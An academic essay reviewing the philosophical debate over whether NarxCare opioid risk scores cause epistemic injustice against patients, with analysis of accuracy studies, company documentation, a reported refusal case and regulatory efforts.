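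Pressure on doctors is not enough to show testimonial injustice, because a frightened doctor may refuse a patient without disbelieving her. Pozzi concludes from this pressure that doctors are likely to withdraw credibility from patients, but offers no evidence for that step in the reply. There might be a psychological connection, since it is easier to turn away someone you have decided not to believe. Automation bias leads to disbelief more directly, because a doctor who trusts the score too much will think the patient is wrong. Pozzi's argument may therefore need Nguyen's explanation more than the reply suggests.

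The difference also affects which reforms would help. If doctors refuse because they trust the scores too much, training should reduce refusals, but if they refuse out of fear, legal protection for doctors who document good reasons for a prescription would probably do more.

### Formal rules and open inspection

Pozzi also says in the reply that doctors have few ways to check whether a score reflects the patient's condition. Burns, in *The epistemic virtues of harnessing rigorous machine learning systems in ethically-sensitive domains*, treats this as a reason to build better systems. Burns says almost the same criticisms apply to human decisions, and argues that formal systems can help correct injustice. Putting a decision into explicit rules makes it more transparent, more consistent and easier to replicate. Burns doubts that an average physician could match such a system on these measures,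 or that anyone could precisely examine a physician's biases at any time, past or present.

An auditor with access to a program can enter the same patient twice, once as a man and once as a woman, and see whether the result changes. Nobody can run this test on a doctor's past judgement of a patient. If the auditor finds a fault in the program, the developers can correct it for every patient, whereas a prejudice shared by thousands of doctors has to be tackled in each of them.

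Burns makes these claims only for "rigorous" systems. A system is rigorous if people can question it at least as accurately and fully as a reasonable person would expect to question a person or group doing the same task. Burns concedes that "current ML-based PDMPs may not be rigorous" but thinks developers could conceivably make them so. Burns treats rigour as necessary but not sufficient for ethical use, and wants the software to supplement the knowledge of prescribers and patients rather than replace it.

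Pozzi's published reply does not mention Burns, but in the January paper Pozzi had already complained of secrecy and the lack of recourse, which could serve as an answer. Under Burns's definition, much depends on who is asking the questions. The company's clients may be able to see the weights, but KFF Health News reports that developers generally do not share the formulas with the public. A patient can ask her doctor why he doesn't believe her and reasonably expect an answer, but she cannot ask NarxCare, so for patients the current system seems to fail Burns's test. The obstacle is commercial secrecy, so disclosure would help more here than the research on interpretable machine learning that Burns discusses.

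Pozzi's other arguments would apply even to a fully open system. Publishing a formula does not show whether a pattern found in a group holds for the individual, so the reference class problem remains. An audit can also miss proxies. A score that never uses a patient's sex can still penalise women if it counts something more common among them, and testing the program with "man" and "woman" would not detect this.

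Consistency can be a disadvantage. Suppose Kathryn and another patient have identical prescription records, but some of Kathryn's prescriptions were for her pets while the other patient took everything herself. A perfectly consistent system gives them the same score, because only their testimony distinguishes them and the formula does not include it. Consistency also causes the coinciding errors that make scale important in the reply to Gillett.

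Burns could answer that doctors should hear the explanation and then override the score. Pozzi would presumably welcome this, since she writes that scores should ideally start a conversation and ends the paper hoping for fairer systems. Their disagreement is therefore smaller than it first appears, as Pozzi mainly criticises software already in use and Burns mainly defends software that developers might build. Still, Burns sees better software as a promising way to reduce testimonial injustice in opioid prescribing, while Pozzi doubts that health services should hand this kind of judgement to machine learning at all.

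### Ubuntu and the missing remedy

In *Ubuntu as a complementary perspective for addressing epistemic (in)justice*, Ferlito and De Proost accept Pozzi's diagnosis and look for a remedy. They note that she describes a shift from interpersonal to structural injustice but does not work out what collective practices would achieve epistemic justice. To fill this gap, they propose Ubuntu, a Southern African concept centred on the close connections between people. They also observe that the debate on epistemic justice and medical AI has mostly been confined to Europe and North America. In their view, an Ubuntu perspective could reduce some of the harm by encouraging community involvement and forward-looking responsibility.

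Community involvement would give people affected by risk scores a say in decisions that developers and health authorities now make. People with chronic pain could help decide which prescriptions should count towards a score, and a patient with sick pets might have warned the developers about veterinary medicines. Forward-looking responsibility means asking who should fix a problem, whether or not anyone was to blame for it. In Kathryn's case, the vet, the pharmacy, the software company and the hospital could each say that they had followed their usual procedures, but they could still share a duty to correct her score and prevent the same thing from happening to other pet owners.

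Forward-looking responsibility suits Pozzi's structural account, which does not require anyone to be at fault. Community involvement is less certain to help. People who take opioids face stigma outside the clinic too, and a community worried about overdoses might ask for stricter scores. Consultation also takes place before or after the appointment, but the patient needs a doctor to listen to her during it.

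In a later paper, *Why we should talk about institutional (dis)trustworthiness and medical machine learning*, De Proost and Pozzi (2024) argue that opacity can make medical institutions less trustworthy and lead to new forms of testimonial injustice. They also discuss how institutions might restore their trustworthiness.

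## Evidence about NarxCare and the debate up to 2026

The accuracy of a risk score partly determines how far a doctor may let it count against a patient's word. The 2023 exchange gave no figures for NarxCare's accuracy, although researchers had published an outside test of one of its scores in 2021.

### The 2021 pharmacy study

Gerald Cochran, an addiction researcher at the University of Utah, and colleagues recruited about 1,500 adults who were collecting opioid prescriptions at 19 pharmacies of a national chain in Ohio and Indiana. They compared each person's narcotic Narx Score with the person's answers to ASSIST, a World Health Organization questionnaire about substance use. They used machine learning to find the cut-offs that best sorted the scores into the questionnaire's levels of low, moderate and high risk. The patients divided as follows:

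| | Low Narx Score | Moderate or high Narx Score |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk on the questionnaire | 37.0% | 17.2% |
| Moderate or high risk on the questionnaire | 13.4% | 32.3% |

The score and the questionnaire agreed for about 69% of patients. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.35. The research network that ran the study describes the score's accuracy as "fair" in CTN Library's *CTN-0093*.

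Patients flagged by the score but not by the questionnaire had about three times the odds of reporting a disability, and reported worse health and more severe pain. Patients the score missed more often reported past overdoses and other drug use. This pattern of errors is unsurprising because the score is calculated from prescriptions alone. Sick people receive more prescriptions, and the database does not record illicit drugs.

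Cochran's team still concluded that the score could serve as a first screen, and put its accuracy at 86.5%. They got that figure by adding three of the four cells in the table (37.0 + 32.3 + 17.2), counting wrongly flagged patients as successes because their pain may have needed attention. That reasoning holds if a pharmacist responds to the flag by asking about pain, but if the pharmacist refuses the prescription, the flag harms a patient who needed more help.

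Bamboo Health presents the study as an endorsement. Its *Peer-Reviewed Study Supports NarxCare as Effective Patient Screening Solution for Opioid Risk* (2024) quotes the recommendation but leaves out the error rates. It also describes NarxCare as helping to assess "vulnerability to opioid use disorder and misuse", language the company avoids in its user manual. Pozzi's description of the software as predicting misuse therefore has more support in the company's marketing than in its technical documents.

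Buonora and colleagues object that the study used a convenience sample from two states and measured no clinical events such as overdoses. They found no published study linking Narx Scores to such outcomes. They cite a false positive rate of 17% and a false negative rate of 13%, but these are percentages of all patients. By the usual definitions, the score wrongly flagged 32% of the low-risk patients (17.2 out of 54.2) and missed 29% of the others (13.4 out of 45.7). Buonora and colleagues also fear that an inflated score could lead to an overdose, because doctors may respond by cutting a patient's dose or ending her care, and both are associated with a higher risk of overdose.

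One of their objections is that the questionnaire is self-reported. This bears on the debate about testimony, because Cochran's team used what patients said about themselves as the standard for checking the score. That choice does not show that doctors should always believe a patient's denial, because patients may be more candid with a researcher than with a doctor who controls their prescriptions.

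Cochran, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *CTN-0138*, describe a planned trial with the same order of trust in 80 Ohio pharmacies, half of which would use a new tool based on the score. When the tool flags a patient, the pharmacist asks her the questionnaire's items on prescription opioids. If her answers indicate low risk, the pharmacist asks about her pain instead. The protocol states that the aim is not to take opioids away, but its main measure of success is a fall in the patient's risk category, which is calculated from the Narx Score. Since dosage makes up a large part of the score, a patient who lost a treatment she needed could count as an improvement.

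### The accuracy of the Overdose Risk Score

Cochran's study did not test the Overdose Risk Score. The main figures on that score come from the company, Bamboo Health. Its *NarxCare User Manual v2.0* (2024) compares the odds of overdose death at each level of the score with the odds among patients below 200, for the state whose data the company used to build the model and for a second state.

| Overdose Risk Score | Odds ratio, original state (2013–2016) | Odds ratio, second state (2017–2023) |
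|---|---|---|
| 000–199 | 1 | 1 |
| 200–299 | 5.2 | 3.8 |
| 300–399 | 14.3 | 3.8 |
| 400–499 | 64.3 | 4.7 |
| 500 and above | 182.4 to 841.3 | 4.8 |

The odds climb steeply with the score in the original state, but in the second they rise at 200 and then barely change, so a score of 450 indicated little more risk than a score of 250. The company warns that the second sample was much smaller, with about 400 deaths and few patients above 500. That makes the last row unreliable, but the smaller sample cannot easily explain the gap between the states at 400–499, where the confidence intervals are far apart (roughly 54 to 81 in the original state and 3 to 8 in the second).

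The company also reports a precision of 73% for the second state. Precision here is the share of flagged patients who died of an overdose. The company says that the model identified 75% of those who died and correctly cleared 73% of those who did not. In a group of 100 people who died and 100 who did not, it would flag 75 of the first and 27 of the second, a precision of about 73%. But only about one person in eighty in the company's sample had died. At the same rates, between 3% and 4% of flagged patients in that sample would be people who died, and the share would be lower among ordinary patients, for whom overdose deaths are rarer still. The manual's counts are even less favourable, since 75% of those who died scored 300 or more, but so did 64% of those who did not.

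A history of medication for opioid addiction has the largest weight in the model, about 30%, so having sought treatment raises a patient's score. Being male has the third-largest weight, about 16%, and also raises the score, although Pozzi worried that the proxies would raise women's scores. In one of the manual's examples, a 56-year-old man whose only recent prescription is for testosterone scores 320.

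Wang, Stofer and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic opacity in opioid risk scoring and the need for transparent AI*, tried to rebuild the model from the company's published description. They tested several kinds of model using California's prescription database and a large set of insurance claims. The models' precision ranged from 0.01 to 0.32, compared with the 0.75 that Wang and colleagues attribute to the company. They suggest the company may have used undisclosed inputs or processing, but stress that the comparison is limited because their models predicted addiction treatment or opioid-related diagnoses, not deaths.

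Much of the gap may be due to how common the outcome was in each dataset. About 1% of the patients in the California data had it, compared with about 11% in the insurance data. A model with the company's reported error rates would have a precision of about 3% in the first group and 26% in the second, which is close to what Wang and colleagues found. Their result is therefore weak evidence that the company is hiding something, but it gives good reason to think that a doctor can learn little about her patient from the advertised precision.

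Research on the score has also moved away from overdoses. In *Preoperative NarxCare overdose risk scores greater than 100*, Khan, Emara and colleagues (2026) studied 5,424 hip replacement patients and found that those with higher scores improved less and were less satisfied a year later. This finding could help surgeons plan care, but it does not show that the score identifies people at risk of overdose.

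### A refusal in Indiana and the petition to the FDA

KFF Health News reported a case that resembles Kathryn's. Elizabeth Amirault has several painful conditions, including bone damage from restricted blood supply. In August 2022, she was at a hospital in Fort Wayne, waiting for a scan before a hip replacement. She says a nurse practitioner told her, "Your Narx Score is so high, I can’t give you any narcotics." Other clinicians had refused her opioids before without mentioning a score.

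If Amirault's own account is accurate, the nurse practitioner gave the score as the reason for refusing. That is more direct evidence than the interviews about prescription databases that Pozzi cites. It does not establish a credibility deficit, because a clinician can believe a patient and still say "I can't". Amirault's pain also had a diagnosed cause, so the refusal did not depend on a lack of physical evidence, which is where Pozzi's argument begins.

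In 2023 the Center for U.S. Policy, a nonprofit organisation, petitioned the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to treat NarxCare as a misbranded medical device. Anson reports in *Petition Asks FDA to Take NarxCare Off the Market* that the petition asked the agency to send NarxCare's maker a warning letter, order a recall and tell health workers not to use the scores. The FDA rejected the petition on 21 July 2023 because enforcement requests fall outside the petition process, so it did not decide whether the scores are safe or whether NarxCare is a device. According to Inside Health Policy, the agency also said it would look into the matter.

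US law exempts some decision-support software from device regulation if a doctor can independently review the basis for its output. Buonora and colleagues read the FDA's 2022 guidance as bringing NarxCare under regulation. Wang and colleagues add that the FDA regards software that gives a risk score for a disease or condition as a device. Even so, they describe NarxCare in February 2026 as still escaping review before marketing, while federal policy was shifting towards removing barriers to medical AI. Bamboo Health insists that its score "does not predict" an overdose death. This claim may matter legally as well as in the clinic, since a product that only summarises records looks less like a diagnostic device.

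Regulation would do more to make NarxCare's scores accurate than to make doctors listen to patients. The FDA could require the company to show that the score works, but a doctor could still use an approved score as a reason to stop listening to a patient.

### Hummel's demand for evidence

Patrik Hummel, a philosopher at the University of Lucerne, offers the most sustained challenge to Pozzi's use of the concept. In *Privilege Under Review* (2026), he accepts that epistemic injustice probably occurs in medicine but argues that critics of medical AI too often assume it. On Fricker's account, they would have to show that prejudice caused the listener's disbelief. Prejudice in this sense resists counterevidence because the person holding it has some emotional investment in it.

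Automation bias doesn't meet that description. A doctor who trusts software too much may have no feelings about the patient's social group and might change her mind at once if someone showed her the score was wrong. Hummel concludes that disbelief caused by automation bias is not clearly an epistemic injustice, though it may be a mistake for other reasons.

Hummel next argues that someone who gets little credibility because she deserves little has not suffered a credibility deficit. Hummel cites the philosopher Morten Byskov, who argues that a person can suffer epistemic injustice only about matters on which she has relevant knowledge. Airline passengers care a great deal about how the pilot flies, but the pilot does not wrong them as knowers by ignoring their advice. If a score became much better than patients and doctors at estimating the risk of addiction, discounting their views on that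 question might be a response to evidence.

Hummel also denies that epistemic injustice, even where it exists, settles what a health service should do. Doctors weigh justice against other principles, such as benefit to the patient, and none always takes priority. A tool that wronged some patients as knowers could still be justified overall. This defence is weak for NarxCare, since Buonora and colleagues found no evidence that the tool reduces deaths or hospital admissions.

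Hummel separates two questions to make these disputes easier to settle. The first is how people define the medical problem. A prescription database might lead a clinic to shift its goal from safe pain relief to fewer prescriptions, and patients should be able to contest that change. The second is whether a tool helps with the problem as defined. Here Hummel emphasises relative accuracy, meaning the score's accuracy compared with that of the judgement or testimony it would displace.

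On that test, Hummel sides with Pozzi about NarxCare. He cites Cochran's finding that over-flagged patients were more often disabled and in pain, along with the lack of independent validation. Because clinicians effectively have to use the system, he argues, it discredits people who possess relevant knowledge, and so "There is EI, resulting from issues with relative accuracy." (EI stands for epistemic injustice.)

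This verdict does not follow from the standard Hummel sets earlier in the paper. The score's inaccuracy shows that patients deserved more credibility than it suggested, but not that prejudice caused the shortfall. The evidence also doesn't establish whether the score is more accurate than doctors' unaided judgements, because Cochran's team compared it with patients' answers, their chosen standard, and not with those judgements. Someone who shares Hummel's caution should probably say that NarxCare has a poor record and that its advantage over an ordinary doctor is unproven.

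Hummel recognises that a demand for evidence can silence people. In fibromyalgia, for example, the pain is real but standard tests detect nothing, so an investigator who accepts only test results will never find that doctors wrongly disbelieved these patients. Evidence about testimonial injustice therefore has to include patients' own accounts.

### An invented example

An example with invented figures shows why accuracy matters. Suppose that 20 out of 1,000 patients misuse opioids.

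| | Weaker score | Stronger score |
|---|---|---|
| Share of misusers flagged | 80% | 95% |
| Share of other patients wrongly flagged | 20% | 1% |
| Misusers flagged | 16 | 19 |
| Other patients flagged | 196 | about 10 |
| Flagged patients who misuse | 7.5% (16 of 212) | 66% (19 of about 29) |

With the weaker score, a flag raises the chance that a patient is misusing drugs from 2% to 7.5%. That is a reason to ask questions, but more than nine in ten flagged patients could truthfully deny misuse. A doctor who treats a flagged patient's denial as a lie will usually be wrong, and the patient will suffer a clear credibility deficit.

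With the stronger score, the doctor has a real reason for doubt. If every flagged patient denies misuse, about two-thirds of the denials are false. But a denial is still some evidence if some misusers would admit the truth. If half of the 19 misusers did, those who still deny misuse would be about evenly split between truthful and untruthful patients, and the doctor should be roughly undecided. In either case, the doctor has learned nothing about whether the patient's pain is real, because people who misuse opioids can also be in pain.

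The result also depends on how common misuse is. Cochran and colleagues say their earlier research put misuse at 20–40% of patients who collect opioids from pharmacies, counting any use other than as prescribed. If the rate were 30%, even the weaker score would be correct for 63% of the patients it flagged (240 of 380). But this broad definition would cover a patient who takes an extra tablet on a bad day, and that is a poor reason to doubt her account of her pain.

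### Injustice without prejudice

In her doctoral dissertation, Pozzi says the harm arises whether or not the score is accurate. This conflicts with Hummel's view if the harm is receiving too little credibility, since an accurate score may justify some doubt. Her claim is easier to defend if the harm is that the patient isn't heard. The stronger invented score still flags about ten innocent patients, and the doctor can identify them only by listening to their explanations. Even a patient whom the doctor will rightly disbelieve has grounds to complain if nobody asked for her side.

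Structural accounts such as Anderson's explain this kind of wrong without requiring a prejudiced individual. Hummel mentions another, the philosopher Kristie Dotson's account of patterns of exclusion. He insists that these accounts also need evidence, but of a different kind. A critic would have to show, for instance, that flagged patients have no effective way to challenge a score, or that the burden falls mainly on certain groups. The lack of any procedure for correcting a score supports the first point, and Cochran's finding about disability is initial evidence for the second.

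Deference without prejudice is not testimonial injustice in Fricker's central sense, but it can be a structural epistemic injustice if the health system regularly prevents patients from giving relevant information and could reasonably do otherwise. The structural description fits NarxCare better and makes better sense of Hummel's verdict.

### Pozzi's later work

Pozzi has since focused more on institutions. In the 2023 paper, she treated trust mainly as something doctors withhold from patients. In a 2024 paper, she and Michiel De Proost also hold the institution responsible for its own trustworthiness, a responsibility that better-trained doctors could not meet alone.

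In work published in 2026, Pozzi and Filippo Santoni de Sio treat epistemic justice as a condition of meaningful human control. As Hummel explains the term, people have such control over an automated system when it responds to human reasons and its outcomes can be traced to human decisions. On this view, a doctor's signature on a refusal would not be enough if the system had left no room for the patient's reasons. This suggests a remedy that the 2023 paper lacked. Before adopting a tool, designers and hospitals could require that it allow patients to contribute and object. Hummel replies that control does not guarantee epistemic justice, since a system may respond to human reasons for putting something else first.

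Pozzi has also written with Martin Sand and Karin Jongsma (2026) about disagreement between clinicians and AI systems. The 2023 reply had already raised the problem of a doctor who believes a patient but has to justify going against the score. A procedure for handling such disagreements could protect that doctor. It would help someone like Kathryn only if her own account counted as a reason to go against the score, since in chronic pain there may be little other evidence.
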